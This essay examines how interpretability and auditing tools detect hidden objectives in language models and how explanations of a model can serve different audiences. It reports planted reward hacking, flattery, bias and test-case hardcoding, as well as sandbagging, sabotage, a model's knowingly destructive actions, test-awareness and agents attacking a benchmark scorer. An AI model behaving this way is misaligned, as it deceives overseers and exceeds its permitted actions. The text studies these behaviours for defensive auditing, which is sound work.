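In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an aim it would not reveal, then asked four teams of researchers to identify it. The aim was a form of reward hacking, or scoring well in training in ways the trainers did not intend. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

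*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes this exercise, which is an auditing game. Its advantage over a real audit is that somebody knows the model's hidden objective. When safety researchers examine a new model and find nothing, they can't tell whether it has no hidden objective or they missed it. But a human team can play only once, because afterward its members know the objective, and four results are too few to show which tools helped.

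Researchers can run the same game with AI agents as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports results for agents that could question the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. The agents found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to stick to an early guess. The rate rose to 42 per cent when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Anthropic says the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be too high.

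### What a sparse autoencoder does

The tool that auditors use most like a search engine for a model's insides is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here a is the activation and b is a constant. Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f, which is never negative, is that feature's activity. Training minimises

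(size of the rebuilding error)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where λ determines how heavily activity counts against the result.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, b were zero, and the network had three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network could rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly by setting the first feature to 3 and the second to 4, with a penalty of 7λ. It could also set the third to 5 and leave the others at zero, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the second solution, which uses one feature instead of two. Researchers hope that a feature which often lowers the penalty like this represents something recognisable.

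The network that imitated Haiku's MLPs in the addition example reproduces a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes an activation in terms of features. An auditor can use it to see which features are active at one place in the network, but not what activated them or what they affect next.

Such a list can still suggest what to ask. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked the guess and confirmed it.

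### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by training the model either on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

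An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows the success rates for some of the tools, averaged over all the models:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
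| Many answers whose first words the agent's side dictated | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Answers from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write varied prompts, and none of the three uses the network's internals. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average for any type of model.

Sparse autoencoders did help with one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI. On one version of this model, agents with only chat found the bias in 1 run out of 16, and agents with a sparse autoencoder found it in 8. The active features were about AI governance and criticism of government, so the agents asked about AI policy until the bias showed. But two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 runs out of 16.

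Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers only for the known test cases. Here the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one.

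This result is less favourable to interpretability than Anthropic's from the year before. The earlier agents worked on a single model and could search its training data, whereas the agents in AuditBench could not search training data. The benefit of interpretability tools also depends on how the model was trained. On models trained more strongly not to confess, tools for inspecting a model's internals lowered the agents' success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

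AuditBench deserves more weight because it covers many models. But researchers planted every behaviour in it, as they did in the earlier game, and an aim that a model picked up gradually in ordinary training might leave fainter traces.

### Starting without a foil

The refused housing applicant knows what happened and what she wanted to happen instead, so her question has what van Fraassen calls a topic and a contrast class. A safety researcher searching for a hidden objective starts with neither. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that activation patching requires knowing which behaviours to test. Wang and colleagues could trace "Mary" because they had already decided to compare it with "John".

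The model that favours Anthropic's staff shows how an auditor might get a foil. Agents with chat alone rarely discovered the favouritism, and none of the tools for inspecting the network's internals helped. Agents with a tool that has the model write the user's messages succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Several of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agents the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies. Asking why the model praises a person rather than criticising them became useful only after most of this work was done.

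The applicant also asks about one letter, while the safety researcher asks about a disposition, which may show only in certain conversations. Suppose a behaviour appears in one conversation in a thousand. The chance of seeing it at least once in 50 randomly chosen conversations is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. It would take about 3,000 conversations to raise the chance to 95 per cent, and then only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. This is the best argument for looking inside. A feature might be active in a conversation where the behaviour itself doesn't appear, as the features for AI governance were when the researchers ran general prompts.

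Selection becomes dangerous for the same reason. An applicant loses nothing if her explanation omits a cause that had no influence on her case. But good explanations of how the biased model answered people from outside Anthropic would all omit the favouritism, however many of them a researcher read. Selecting by size of effect doesn't solve this, because the program that prunes an attribution graph removes features with little influence on the prompt in question, and one of those features could decide the answer to a different prompt.

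Researchers who compare a model's outputs can also miss an objective that affects all of them equally. For example, if a model flatters every poet to the same degree, comparing its praise for two poems won't reveal the flattery.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates these two possibilities. It argues that severe, "pervasive" misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. For misalignment that depends on the context, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it concedes that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Both claims depend on how likely it is that the auditors have missed something, and listing the reasons for a particular answer would not settle that.

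### The model before and after training

Contrast is still useful in safety research. A model's constant flattery stands out when researchers compare it with an earlier version that didn't flatter. Van Bouwel and Weber's list of contrastive questions includes why a thing has one property now when it had another earlier. A safety researcher can begin to answer this question before knowing what the property is, by looking for whatever has changed.

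The simplest method is to run both versions of a model on the same text and subtract one version's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an AI agent with access to these differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

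Crosscoders apply the idea of the sparse autoencoder to both versions at once. The researcher joins the two activations into a single list, twice as long,

a_joint = [a_before ; a_after]

and trains one set of features to rebuild it. Some features will help to rebuild both halves. A feature that helps only with the second half may be something that the training created. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* suspects that this is a roundabout way to find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on a secret signal, because the change itself is what the auditor wants to see.

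The foil can be a different model rather than an older version of the same one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different companies, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. The researchers tested features that seemed relevant to a difference in behaviour by changing their strength.

Minder and colleagues also mention a technique by Aranguri and McGrath that exaggerates the change in the scores for the next word. It can be written as

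amplified score = after + k × (after − before)

Suppose an ordinary word scores 8 both before and after training, while a harmful one rises from 1 to 3. The harmful word still scores far lower, so a tester would probably never see it. With k = 3, its amplified score is 3 + 3 × 2 = 9, while the ordinary word stays at 8. The model now writes the harmful word, so the tester knows what to investigate.

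These comparisons give the auditor a foil, but it may be the wrong one. If the earlier version already had the unwanted aim, subtracting it from the later version removes that aim along with everything else the two share. Training also makes many intended changes, and the auditor has to recognise the unwanted one among them. Minder and colleagues' models had learned something narrow, which makes the relevant change easier to recognise than it would be after a commercial model's long and varied training.

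A badly chosen contrast can mislead an investigation. The honesty tool in AuditBench subtracted activations for dishonest answers from activations for honest ones, then added the result to the model's activations as it generated text. Steering often produced confessions to faults the models did not have. Agents using the tool followed up these confessions and did considerably worse than agents with no extra tool.

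### Audits and system cards in 2026

All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and the test covered only five models.

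An auditor who only talks to a model can miss what it is hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could see only the models' answers failed to identify which models were doing this.

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested it. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had experimented with sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language) as "practical tools" for investigating behaviour.

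According to the June card for Claude Mythos 5, the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. This has the form of a contrastive answer, in which the model acted despite recognising a limit rather than because it failed to recognise one. The distinction matters for correcting the behaviour, because teaching a model where the limits are won't help if it already represents them. But researchers would have to alter this representation to find out whether it influenced what the model did.

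They seem to have done something like this for emotions in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that model's card, they derived directions for emotions from stories about characters who felt them. Adding positive-emotion directions made destructive actions more common, and adding negative-emotion directions made such actions rarer. The summary also describes a tool that puts activations into words, though some of its output may be made up. The auditors treated a concept as well supported if it appeared consistently in the tool's output at different positions in the text. This consistency rules out a random error, but not a mistake the tool makes every time.

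More recent models have made behavioural tests harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The auditor now needs to know whether a model behaves well because it is being tested. The obvious foil is the same model when nobody is testing it, which a test can't easily supply.

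Interpretability is only one of Anthropic's sources of evidence here, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A critique of an earlier card, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that most of the AI evaluators come from the same family as the model, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. It also says that none of this shows that the model is unsafe.

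Written reasoning was also the main evidence about motive after about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, concludes that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand the program that scored the test "rather than stealing answer keys". METR had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Because most agents showed both interests, the conclusion rests on a second judgement about each agent's primary motive, which was the scorer in about 60 per cent of cases and solutions or records in about 30 per cent. METR says it had no time to check these classifications carefully and that the two motives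 were often hard to tell apart. Many agents already believed that their task had no legitimate solution, which makes the conclusion more plausible. But the investigators could not query the main model, and looked only at what the agents wrote and did. Their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour, which METR wants future investigations to examine, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

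### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what interpretability should offer people who have to make such judgements. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in the field, two of which conflict on this question. Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability aim to understand a network's mechanisms completely. Those pursuing pragmatic interpretability look for interventions that make models safer, and measure progress on proxy tasks that stand in for the real problem.

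The case for completeness is that an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden aim has to know that no part of the network serves one, and a partial description can't show that. Craver and Kaplan require an explanation to be complete only for one contrast, but the auditor would need an explanation that covers every contrast that might matter, including those nobody has thought of.

Nobody has such an account even of GPT-2 small, and companies release new models every few months. A pragmatist would therefore ask whether a tool helps an auditor find more today. AuditBench takes this approach because it counts successes, regardless of what kind of understanding produced them. By that measure, an auditor with limited time should start with varied prompts and turn to sparse autoencoders if those find nothing.

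A defender of the ambitious programme can reply that the proxy is too easy. Prompting finds a planted behaviour if the model can be made to show it, but the most worrying model behaves well whenever it might be observed. Taylor and colleagues' game suggests that this worry is reasonable. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence. Both sides face this risk, since an unfinished attempt at complete understanding also yields only partial understanding.

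The pragmatists have the stronger case when the decision is whether to release a model next month, because a complete account won't be ready by then. But they can't offer the assurance that a complete account would give, so they must rely on several imperfect methods that are unlikely to miss the same thing. This makes the critic's point about evaluators from one model family more serious. If the model, the agent that questions it and the agent that labels its features all learned from similar data, they may well have the same blind spots.

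## Proposals to serve every audience from one account

An organisation that has to answer an applicant, a regulator, an auditor and a safety researcher would save work by keeping one account of its model and drawing every answer from it. A single account would also make it harder to give them inconsistent answers. The idea predates the networks it would apply to, as does the main objection, which is that nobody can say what a good explanation is before knowing who it is for.

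### The whole story and its parts

Suppose a Geiger counter clicks near a rock, and someone explains that the rock contains uranium. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, argues that such a brief remark counts as an explanation because it gives us true information about an "ideal explanatory text", which would also describe radioactive decay, how the counter works and much else. For a causal process, the text would cover every link in the chain that led to the event, the mechanism at each link and the laws behind it, at every level of description.

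On this view, a statement carries explanatory information to the extent that someone who hasn't seen the ideal text could use the statement to answer questions about its contents. Statements can therefore be more or less explanatory. Even "the ideal text is more than a hundred words long" explains something, though Railton puts it at the very bottom of the scale.

Railton's ideal text includes whatever worked against the outcome. Suppose a herbicide cuts a milkweed plant's chance of surviving the next 24 hours from 99.99 to 5 per cent, and the plant survives. Railton counts the spraying as part of the explanation of its survival. By the same reasoning, the heads that lowered the score of "Mary" belong in the ideal text for that prediction.

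Nobody could write such a text down, since it might be infinite. Railton says that scientists aim only to be able to produce any part of it on request. A chemist may not care how his reagents came into being, while a cosmologist may be interested in just that and a geologist in how they spread over the Earth's surface. Similarly, the applicant and the safety researcher could read different parts of one text about the housing association's model. If two parts contradicted each other, at least one would be wrong.

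Some questions have no answer even in the ideal text. If an atom decays by chance, there is no reason why it decayed rather than not. Chatbots raise a similar problem, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose the model gives "Rome" a probability of 40 per cent and "Italy" 38, and the software draws "Italy". Nothing in the network explains why the chatbot wrote "Italy" rather than "Rome", so an honest explainer would attribute the choice to the random draw and not look for a reason in the attention heads.

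### Why safety might need the whole

Most research on explainable AI develops many methods and matches one of them to each audience and situation. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this "divide and conquer" and think it fails to give the public an understanding it needs of how the system works as a whole. Counterfactual explanations, for example, serve their purpose, but no number of them provides that understanding. Without it, they argue, nobody can predict what the system will do in untested situations, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

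Their main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the internet. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Highlighting the label as the important part of the picture would not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers then discovered neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

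They also describe a successful piece of mechanistic work, in which Chris Olah and colleagues studied how InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects curves. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters in five layers, but it can be summarised in a sentence or two: simple edge detectors combine into lines and early curves, which combine into curves. To show that the neurons were not just recognising particular curved objects, the group showed them artificial curves with different colours and fills. One member then followed the description to set a curve detector's weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

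This is unusually good evidence for a mechanistic description, but a curve detector is only a small part of a whole system. The CLIP example also supports mechanistic description less than it seems to. Anyone who thinks of writing a label can expose the weakness with an apple and a piece of paper, so knowing about the neurons mainly helps by suggesting what to try. In AuditBench, varied prompts suggested what to try better than tools for inspecting a model's internals did. The legal support for the argument has also weakened. Kästner and Crook quote a draft of the EU AI Act that required overseers to "fully understand" a high-risk system's capacities and limitations, whereas the final version requires a proper understanding of the relevant ones.

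They see the specialised methods as complementary and a functional account of the whole system as meant for experts. They don't claim that one explanation would suit everybody. Laypeople would benefit indirectly, because their trust in a technology often rests on the belief that someone understands it deeply. People ride in lifts on that basis, but they can do so because inspectors check the lifts, not because anyone explains them.

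### Explaining for a purpose

In 2019, the philosopher Andrés Páez argued that research on explainable AI should first work out what it means to understand a model. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) starts from a similar idea. It defines an explanation as something an explainer tells an audience so that the audience can understand, and understanding as the ability to draw the inferences that some purpose requires. If Mo says he understands his fridge, he may mean only that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks down, he says he doesn't understand it, because he can't repair it. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give that audience what it needs to draw the relevant inferences, so we can't say whether a model is explainable without specifying the audience and the purpose.

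One of their examples uses a rule simple enough to state without describing a circuit. A system predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, and researchers discover that activity in a certain group of pixels makes it more likely to predict a jam. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule means nothing to a traffic planner. If they show the turn-off to a road that leads to the junction, the planner understands at once and can work out how roadworks might affect the predictions. If they show a car park in another part of the city, the planner knows what the system responds to but not why it should matter. The description of the system is equally complete in all three cases, but it connects differently to the planner's knowledge of the city.

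In a study that Nyrup and Robinson cite, doctors who used a tool for detecting sepsis showed little interest in the cause of the sepsis, because it would not change the treatment. They wanted to know which data the tool used, how it had been validated and which decisions it was meant to support. Examining a network's internals could help answer only the question about data.

Other frameworks assign questions to roles. As Nyrup and Robinson report, Richard Tomsett and his colleagues distinguish people who create a system, operate it, examine it or are subject to its decisions, and argue that each role has its own goals. Carlos Zednik matches questions to these roles. An operator needs to know what the system does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. An affected person needs to know why the outputs are appropriate, meaning which regularities in the world make them a reliable guide.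 Zednik draws on the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for anything that processes information: what it computes and why, by what procedure, and in what hardware. A circuit belongs to the level of procedure because it describes how the network gets from input to output, which is not what the operator or the affected person needs to know.

The circuit can still be useful to them. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that the best explanation of a prediction may draw on the model even when the people who want the explanation have no interest in the model itself. The housing applicant doesn't ask about features for postcodes, but without them the association might never have thought of testing her postcode.

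The weakness of defining explanation by purpose is that someone has to choose the purpose. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts a patient will not wake from a coma. The relatives believe in astrology, and the only aim is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness. An account of the position of the stars would then be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that coherence is rarely the only aim, and that giving relatives only a coherent story would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative. This is a fair reply when people debate the purpose openly, but a company that has privately decided to reassure its customers won't start that debate.

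### What the defenders of mechanisms concede

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, starts from nearly the opposite view, that a trained network already contains its own explanation in the internal computations that lead from input to output. Researchers try to extract this explanation, and their account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the final answers is not enough, so Claude's account of carrying the 1 would fail this test even though it ended in the right sum.

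Yet the same paper concedes that the best explanation for someone depends on the concepts they already have and on what they want to do. Somebody who wants to steer a model roughly can work with a coarser account than somebody who has to guarantee its behaviour. The paper quotes a saying from the field, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and adds that someone must also choose how to measure precision.

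These positions are compatible, because the network computes the same thing whoever is reading, while the best description of it depends on the reader. This makes a single account difficult, since it may need several descriptions of the same thing. When researchers train sparse autoencoders with different settings, one may find a single feature where another finds several finer ones. Williams and colleagues note that researchers often treat this "feature splitting" as a problem because they assume that only one of the results can be the true list of features. If Williams and colleagues are right to doubt that, an account meant for everyone should keep both descriptions. For example, one autoencoder might have a feature for addresses, and another might have separate features for postcodes and street names. An auditor checking for discrimination by postcode would need the finer description.

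### A formula anyone can read and a network nobody can

Each side is partly right. The lender's three-factor formula determines the true answer to every contrastive question about its scores, but it doesn't determine which question the applicant is asking, which cause to name or what words to use. Which true answer is useful to her depends on her situation.

Räz goes further, concluding that a full account of what a model does for every input entails the answer to every counterfactual question about it, so anyone who can grasp the account no longer needs the individual answers. He adds that people often can't grasp it and then have to rely on approximations or single cases. Even for the lender's formula, his conclusion seems to hold for an expert but not for the applicant, who would still have to work out which changes matter to her.

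With 70 billion parameters, the parameters and the letter together still entail the model's output, and unlike Railton's ideal text, they exist on somebody's computer. No one can read that many parameters, but anyone with access to the model can answer any single question of the form "what if the letter had been different in this way?" by changing the letter and running the model again.

It doesn't show which questions to ask. Suppose the letter contains 20 statements and the association wants to know which of them led to the refusal. It could remove each in turn with 20 runs, and each pair with another 190. Trying every combination would take 2²⁰ runs, or about a million. At one second per run, that would take 12 days for one letter and would cover only deletions.

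A complete record of one run also would not reveal what holds for letters in general. Railton discusses a similar case in physics. The ideal text for a gas at rest in a container would follow every molecule. Statistical physics does not track them, but it establishes that almost any starting arrangement would have led to the same result. That is a fact about the process that the path of each molecule does not make obvious. "The model refuses nearly every letter that mentions no income" would be a fact of this kind.

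Mechanistic research tries to supply such general facts. Kästner and Crook argue that models like GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, are not too big for it. Nobody has to examine the parameters one by one, they reply, because the same patterns recur in many places, a fairly abstract description is often enough, and findings about one model may carry over to another. This is reasonable, but it gives up the ability to answer every contrast, which made a single account attractive. Only a complete account entails all those answers, and a circuit covers just the contrast its analyst chose.

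The lender's formula is both complete and readable. Nobody has a description of a large network that is both. The parameters specify the network completely, but people can't read them, and the mechanistic description they can read is only partial.

Better research might narrow the gap if people can learn the network's concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that they can "explanatory optimism". In its weak form, this is the belief that humans can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour, and in its strong form, all of it. They don't argue for either form, and ask others to prove or refute them. They also point out that a mechanistic explanation covers only the network, while people deal with a system that may run the network many times, give it tools or combine it with other models.

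Another proposal, from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is to use a model that people can read in the first place. Räz cites results suggesting that readable models can do about as well as opaque ones on tabular data. If so, a credit agency has little excuse for using an opaque model. Those results don't cover letters, though the association could perhaps replace the letter with a form.

### One record and several explanations

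Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, describe how Wesley Salmon dealt with the horoscope problem. He thought that a purely pragmatic theory could not say which facts are objectively relevant to an explanation, and suggested that Railton's ideal text could help. This points to a compromise for neural networks. The organisation keeps one record, which limits what it may truthfully say, and derives a separate explanation for each audience. The procedure would have five steps:

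1. Fix the audience and the foil.
2. Query the record.
3. Select from the results.
4. Put the selection into words.
5. Check the words against the record.

The record would have to contain more than a circuit. It would need the exact version of the model, the letter and the words around it, the scores, the result of every test with a changed letter, and each mechanistic finding together with the contrast and settings that produced it. It would also need facts from outside the network, such as whether an employee read the letter. Suppose the association's record contains these invented results for the refused applicant:

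| Change to the letter | Lead of "refuse" over "approve" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | refuse |
| States her income | −0.6 | approve |
| Different postcode | −0.2 | approve |
| Doesn't mention her dog | 0.4 | refuse |

**Fixing the foil.** The applicant most likely means "why refuse rather than approve?", but she may mean "why refuse rather than refer my letter to a human?" An explainer who guesses wrong will give a true answer to a question she didn't ask, and one who prefers an easier question may answer that one on purpose. The applicant can check this step herself if the association tells her which question it is answering. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) describes explanation as a goal-directed activity in a particular situation, which suggests a conversation rather than a notice, and a conversation would at least let her object.

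Räz also worries about this step because any foil excludes some answers, and those may be the ones that matter. If the association offers to explain which changes to her letter would have altered the decision, it has already assumed that the letter should change and not the model. She may want to ask why the association uses this model rather than another, or why it lets a model decide at all, and no record of the network's workings could contain the answer.

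**Querying the record.** The record may not contain the answer, as when the analysts studied only "refuse" and "approve" and the applicant asks about "refer". The association may have tested a later version of the model than the one that processed her letter. Or a changed letter may be worded so oddly that we learn little about ordinary letters from the result. The applicant can't detect any of these problems, but an expert with access to the model can by repeating the runs. Checking a circuit is harder, for the reasons Mahale's 15,840 analyses showed.

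**Selecting.** Stating her income has the largest effect, moving the lead by 1.7 points. The postcode moves it by 1.3, which is also enough to change the decision, and is far more awkward for the association. A rule of naming only the largest cause, or only what she can change before her next application, would hide the postcode. The dog moves the lead by 0.7, which is not enough to change the decision, so leaving it out is harmless if she is asking only about the decision.

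According to Räz, a simplified explanation misleads laypeople if it doesn't say how it departs from the full one, and overloads them if it does. He suggests pairing it with an expert who can tell each person which gaps matter for their goals, but concedes that this takes far more resources. A less demanding, partial remedy would be to disclose the number of omissions: "Either of two changes would have been enough, and this is one of them." The recipient would then know to ask for the other. An authority could also set the selection rule in advance, for example that the association must always mention a postcode that changed a decision. An auditor could then compare the association's explanations with the record.

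If the association has a language model write the letter to her, the model may add a sensible reason that appears nowhere in the record. It may also describe the decision as if a thoughtful official had made it ("we weighed your circumstances carefully"), which encourages false expectations of the system. Mahale avoided the first problem by using a fixed rule to turn circuits into statements. A fixed rule is easier to audit but can't respond to a follow-up question. Another option is to use models trained to report on their own workings, but so far these have answered only narrow questions that researchers set in advance.

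Under Nyrup and Robinson's definition, an explanation should let the reader draw the right inferences. The association could therefore test the wording by having a sample of people read it and predict what the model would do with slightly different letters. Asking whether they found it helpful would be a poor substitute, because satisfaction and accuracy diverged so widely in the experiments with the drink-driving app.

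Someone then has to check the finished sentence by turning it back into a prediction and running the model. "We would have approved you if you had stated your income" is easy to check, because the checker could add the income to the letter in ten wordings and count the approvals. If the model approved only seven of the ten letters, the sentence would be too confident.

Other sentences can't fail such a check because they predict nothing. "Your letter was not convincing enough" is one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, have a useful criterion here, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch. Good explanations are hard to vary. They score an explanation E as

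log(probability of the data if E is true) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if small edits lower the score. The association could replace "convincing" with "detailed" or "personal" and the sentence would fit the refusal as well as before. If it replaced "income" with "dog", the record would contradict it.

This check covers only the sentence's content. A sentence about her income would pass it even if the association had left out the postcode on purpose, so the selection needs a separate check. An authority or court could make both checks, as in the EU Court's arrangement, but it would have to look at more than disputed trade secrets.

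### When the explanations meet

Explanations that each pass their own check might still seem inconsistent when compared. Suppose an auditor changes only the postcode in a thousand letters and the decision changes in 60 of them. The association tells the regulator that postcodes affect 6 per cent of decisions. It tells our applicant that a different postcode would have got her approved. It tells her neighbour, who also didn't state his income and whose letter was weaker in other ways, that a different postcode would have made no difference. If the neighbours compare letters, they will probably think that one of them has been lied to, although all three statements are true.

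An actual contradiction would arise if the association told the regulator that the model ignored postcodes altogether, because the applicant's letter would show that this was false. The best practical argument for a common record is that separate teams, writing explanations from separate analyses, might never notice such a contradiction. But someone still has to compare the explanations. Neither the applicant nor the regulator normally sees both, so the task would fall to an auditor with access to them.

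The safety researcher fits the procedure least well. She usually has no foil at the start, and the record contains only tests that somebody has already thought to run. She would therefore use the record mostly to find out which tests are missing, and would then add them. If she discovered that the model favours applicants who praise the association, the applicant's explanation might also have to change, because nobody had tested the effect of adding a compliment to the application. The dog and the income would still have had the same effects.
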